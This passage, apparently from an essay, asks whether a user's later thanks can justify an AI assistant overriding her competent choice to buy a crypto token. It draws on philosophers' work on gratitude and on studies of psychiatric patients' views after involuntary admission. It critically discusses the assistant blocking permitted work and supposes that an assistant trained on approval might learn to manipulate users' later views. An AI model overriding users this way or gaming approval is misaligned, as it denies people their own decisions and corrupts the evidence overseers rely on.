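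According to Fred Berger and others, helping someone without her agreement can show disregard for her autonomy, which undermines the helper's claim to gratitude. But disregard comes in degrees. A sister who listens for an hour and says openly what she is about to do shows less of it than one who hides the phone while Ana is in the shower. The Encyclopedia notes that we can also treat the conditions for gratitude as affecting how much a person owes. If so, Berger's point reduces the gratitude Ana owes but doesn't always eliminate it.

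Terrance McConnell thinks people can owe gratitude for something they never wanted. His example is a child who accepts an offer to pay her college fees even though she doesn't want to go to college. This doesn't settle Ana's case, because the child accepts the offer, whereas Ana neither wanted her sister's help nor agreed to it.

Simmons adds that a person owes no gratitude if she objects to receiving the benefit from that particular giver, as a son might object to his once-abusive father paying for college. McConnell disagrees, especially if the son takes the money. Their dispute matters for companies because Ana might tolerate interference from her sister that she would not accept from a business that profits from her account.

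### Thanks for the concern, anger at the interference

Ana might say, "Thank you for worrying about me, and never take my phone again." This makes sense if her gratitude and her resentment are about different things. Her sister lost a night's sleep and risked a long quarrel because she cared what happened to Ana, but she also took over a decision that was Ana's to make. Kant thought that "heartfelt benevolence" calls for something like gratitude even when the benevolent person does nothing, so Ana can be grateful for her sister's concern without approving of what her sister did.

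Ana's sister could have really cared about her while giving too little weight to her right to decide. People often care more about someone's welfare than about her authority over it, which makes their concern flawed but doesn't show that they have none.

Carelessness is a more serious problem. According to the Encyclopedia, Dowling argues that someone who harms a person while trying to help her may not deserve gratitude, particularly if he should have known about the risk. If the token had tripled in value overnight and the sister had never asked what it was, Ana might owe her little even for meaning well.

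If the assistant instead stops the order by refusing to sign it, Ana keeps the same money and has much the same complaint, which she can take to the company. But unless the assistant has some regard for her, it has shown no concern that she could thank it for. She could be grateful to designers who wanted to protect customers like her, but they decided in advance that her refusal wouldn't count, so Berger's point applies to them too, and none of them stayed up with her. So even if a machine's override saves Ana just as much, it may give her less to be grateful for without reducing her complaint.

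### Consent that comes afterwards

Suppose Ana thanks the assistant a week later and means it. The company might take her thanks as proof that it was right to block her.

Dworkin's 1971 essay, also called *Paternalism*, contains an early version of this idea. He describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom, and he calls this later recognition "future-oriented consent". For example, a mother who makes her son finish school is betting that he will agree with her when he is thirty. Dworkin presents this as a limit on parents' power, since they should impose only what the child will come to see as right. He doesn't say that the child's later approval would justify every restriction.

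For adults, Dworkin mainly asks what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses, but he also appeals to hindsight. He imagines a driver who knows the risks and thinks fastening a seat belt isn't worth the trouble. Dworkin says that if a crash left this man badly injured, he would admit that the inconvenience hadn't been so bad, which suggests he had been giving it too much weight. A company could reason the same way about Ana. But the inference is weaker than it looks, because most people who lose a bet wish they hadn't made it, even if the bet was sensible.

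The psychiatrist Alan Stone applied similar reasoning to involuntary treatment in *Mental Health and Law* (1975), and called it the "thank you theory". He wanted the criminal law to deal with dangerous behaviour, and people to be committed to hospital because treatment could benefit them. In a review of the book, Robitscher quotes Stone's criteria: a serious and reliably diagnosed mental illness, an incompetent refusal, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. Stone then asks whether a reasonable person as ill as the patient would give up some freedom in that institution for the results that treatment produces in similar cases.

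The theory's name is misleading, because the test doesn't require the patient to thank anyone. Treatment could pass the test even if she never forgives her doctors, or fail it even if she later thanks them. The theory also doesn't help the company in Ana's case, because she isn't ill and refused competently.

### What later approval can show

Ana's thanks come too late to authorise the assistant's refusal. If a colleague reads her diary and she later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him and perhaps given up her right to complain, but he still had no permission when he opened it. If later approval could justify an override, whether the override was right would also depend on luck. If the token had tripled in value, Ana would probably have been furious, even though the assistant would have had the same information when it refused.

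Alan Wertheimer gave later approval a smaller role, in a passage quoted in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. He argued that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve of coercive treatment, this shows that doctors may have been right not to give their earlier refusals too much weight, though it doesn't remove the force of those refusals. Approval is then evidence about how to weigh similar refusals, and it is more useful for deciding how to treat future patients than for excusing past coercion.

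The strength of this evidence depends on what produced the approval. In *Confessions of a non compliant patient*, a former psychiatric patient describes being expected to feel grateful for a total disregard of their wishes, with anything less counted as a further symptom. Patients in that position have a strong reason to say thank you, and nothing they say can count against the treatment.

Even without such pressure, people tend to make their peace with what has happened to them. Let *g* be the share of users who approve of an override that was good for them, and *h* the share who approve of one that wasn't. An approval then changes the odds that the override was good as follows:

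odds after = odds before × g / h

Suppose a company is right to block half of the transfers it blocks. If *g* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.2, Ana's thanks raise the chance that it was right to block hers from 50% to 80%. If *g* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.7, because most people approve whatever happens, her thanks raise it only to 56%. These figures are invented, but they show that a high approval rate can be weak evidence that overrides are good if people approve of bad ones almost as often.

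A company that expects 70 of every 100 customers it blocks to thank it later also expects 30 never to approve, and the gratitude of the 70 doesn't give it permission to override the 30. Dworkin wanted a heavy burden of proof for paternalistic laws, so the company would need a better defense than that every general rule treats some people badly. He wrote that it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. Taken literally, which he probably didn't intend, this would require an interference to be right more than ten times in eleven, or about 91% of the time, well above the company's 70% if later approval is the measure.

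### When the same system shapes the later view

Ana's sister may get one conversation over breakfast to defend herself, but the assistant is with Ana all day. It can choose which news about the token she sees, mention people who lost their deposits, and pick when to ask whether she is glad it stepped in. If the price triples, it can stop mentioning the token. Even if nobody intends to deceive her, an assistant that rates the token as a bad investment could shift her view without her noticing, much as the biased language model did in the experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite.

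The problem gets worse if the company trains the assistant on customers' later approval. The assistant could earn more approval by blocking only the transfers that customers will be glad to have missed, or by learning to make customers glad about whatever it blocked. The approval rate would rise either way, and persuading people may well be easier than predicting what is good for them. If the assistant learned to persuade, *h* in the formula would approach *g*, until an approval carried no information.

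The company could have someone other than the assistant ask the question, after giving Ana a plain account of what the assistant blocked and what has happened to the token since. It could also choose half of the blocked customers at random and send them a notice of the refusal without the assistant's commentary. If 75% of the customers who heard the commentary approved, and 50% of the others did, the commentary would account for a third of the approval in the first group. Someone would still have to read the commentary to judge whether it misled customers, since it may have told them something true and important.

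### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

Psychiatric hospitals are a useful place to test whether people later approve of help they refused, because doctors there sometimes override a refusal and researchers have asked patients about it afterwards. In *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues interviewed involuntary patients in eleven European countries within a week of admission and later asked them whether admitting them had been right or wrong. In *Civil Commitment*, Edelsohn and Hiday telephoned people in North Carolina six months after a court hearing on whether to commit them.

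Two American studies set out to test Stone's theory more directly. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, interviewed state hospital patients again at discharge. *Patients' Revisions* followed voluntary and involuntary patients from Pennsylvania and Virginia after they went home.

| Study | When patients looked back | Interviewed again | Later view |
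|---|---|---|---|
| Priebe and colleagues | Three months after admission | 1,613 of 2,326 | 63% thought their admission right |
| Edelsohn and Hiday | Six months after the hearing | 187 of 587 living in the community | 54% thought they should have been in hospital |
| *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* | Some weeks after discharge | 270 of 433 | 33 of 64 who had denied needing hospital now said they had needed it |
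| Beck and Golowka | At discharge | 60 of 104 | 15 of nearly 40 doubtful involuntary patients now found it helpful |

Roughly half or more of the patients in the three larger follow-ups came to agree with the doctors or already did. The European figure rose from 55% at one month to 63% at three. But the studies don't measure quite the same thing. Some of the European patients may have agreed with their admission from the start, whereas all 64 Americans had said they didn't need to be in hospital. Afterwards, 61% of the involuntary patients among them still said they hadn't needed to be there.

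Many patients are also missing from these figures. If a share *r* of patients answer the later question and a share *a* of those approve, the true approval rate lies somewhere between

ar and ar + (1 − r)

depending on what the others would have said. For the European study, *r* is 0.69 and *a* is 0.63, so the rate among the 2,326 patients could be anything from 44% to 74%. The researchers had also interviewed only about half of the eligible patients in the first place. The extremes are unlikely, and the patients they lost resembled the rest on the characteristics they checked, but those characteristics didn't include how angry the patients were.

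The other studies have similar gaps. Edelsohn and Hiday telephoned only people living in the community, which left out 98 who were in hospital at six months. *Patients' Revisions* points out that Beck and Golowka were more likely to re-interview patients who had done well.

Patients can also think their admission was necessary without being grateful for it. In *Patients' Revisions*, many patients changed their minds about needing hospital, but as a group they felt just as coerced weeks later as they had at admission. The researchers found little sign of gratitude and suggested that "thank you" was the wrong name for what they saw. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found that two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Ana could likewise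 agree that the assistant saved her money and still resent what it did.

Gratitude does seem more common among young people treated for anorexia. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many of them later express gratitude for treatment they had resisted, especially if they trust their families and doctors and understand that the aim was to save their lives. The paper adds that later gratitude doesn't usually count in medicine as a justification for paternalism, though some writers make an exception for anorexia. Ana's case differs in nearly every respect that might explain those patients' gratitude. She is an adult, her life isn't in danger, and she has no illness that distorts how she sees what she is choosing.

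How doctors override a patient seems to affect what she thinks later. Among patients in *Patients' Revisions* who at first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 72% of those who hadn't felt coerced later changed their minds, compared with 44% of those who had. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which probably draws on the same patients as Priebe's European study, found that 57.7% of patients given medication by force later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the rest. Staff may use force mainly on the patients who object most strongly, so force might not explain the whole difference.

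Approval also varied widely between countries, from 46% to 86% at three months. Priebe and colleagues noted that views tended to be more favourable where the law protected patients better, but this left many of the differences unexplained, and they called the interpretation speculative. If the connection is real, a company that gives Ana reasons and a quick appeal may do more to earn her later approval than one that only improves its predictions.

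Interviews in which patients describe their experience in their own words give a bleaker picture. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* reviewed 291 studies of this kind and found at least one negative experience in 279 of them and at least one positive experience in 167. These are counts of studies, so they don't show how many patients were content. They suggest that a hospital or a company could easily find a grateful person to quote, regardless of what most of the others thought.

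### Accepting an override in advance

Research on AI assistants has mostly measured acceptance. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) ran a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios to test whether people recognise when an AI assistant oversteps. Participants broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. She seems to use "soft" for gentler kinds of help, so the result doesn't show support for Feinberg's rule about voluntary choices. In a companion study of 272 people, *From Whether to How Much* (2025), participants most often chose to delegate only part of a task.

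Participants in the larger study resisted fully autonomous actions but didn't always think these actions reduced their own autonomy. They may have had other worries, such as mistakes. People may also overlook some losses of control. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* suggests that because AI systems are opaque, people may not notice a restriction, and so may never feel reactance, the urge to push back against it. If so, a lack of complaints about an assistant is weak evidence that its users accept what it does.

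Someone can wholeheartedly accept an override in a scenario without approving of one that has actually happened. In Edelsohn and Hiday's interviews, 61% of the people they reached said they would want to be committed if they became sick and dangerous, but only 25% thought they had been dangerous when they were committed. At least a third of the group therefore endorsed the rule for the future without agreeing that they had met its condition in the past.

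Ana might similarly tell her assistant at noon to stop her from doing anything stupid, then insist at 2 a.m. that buying the token isn't stupid. Her earlier instruction doesn't help much, because she and the assistant will disagree about when it applies. A spending limit in euros would leave less room for disagreement.

Unlike a general attitude to AI assistants, later thanks can still give the company a reason to ask for consent to future holds. When Ana says she is glad the assistant blocked her transfer, the company can ask whether she wants it to do the same next time, and on what terms. If she says yes, the next hold has her consent. If she says she is glad but never wants it to happen again, her gladness doesn't permit the company to ignore that instruction.
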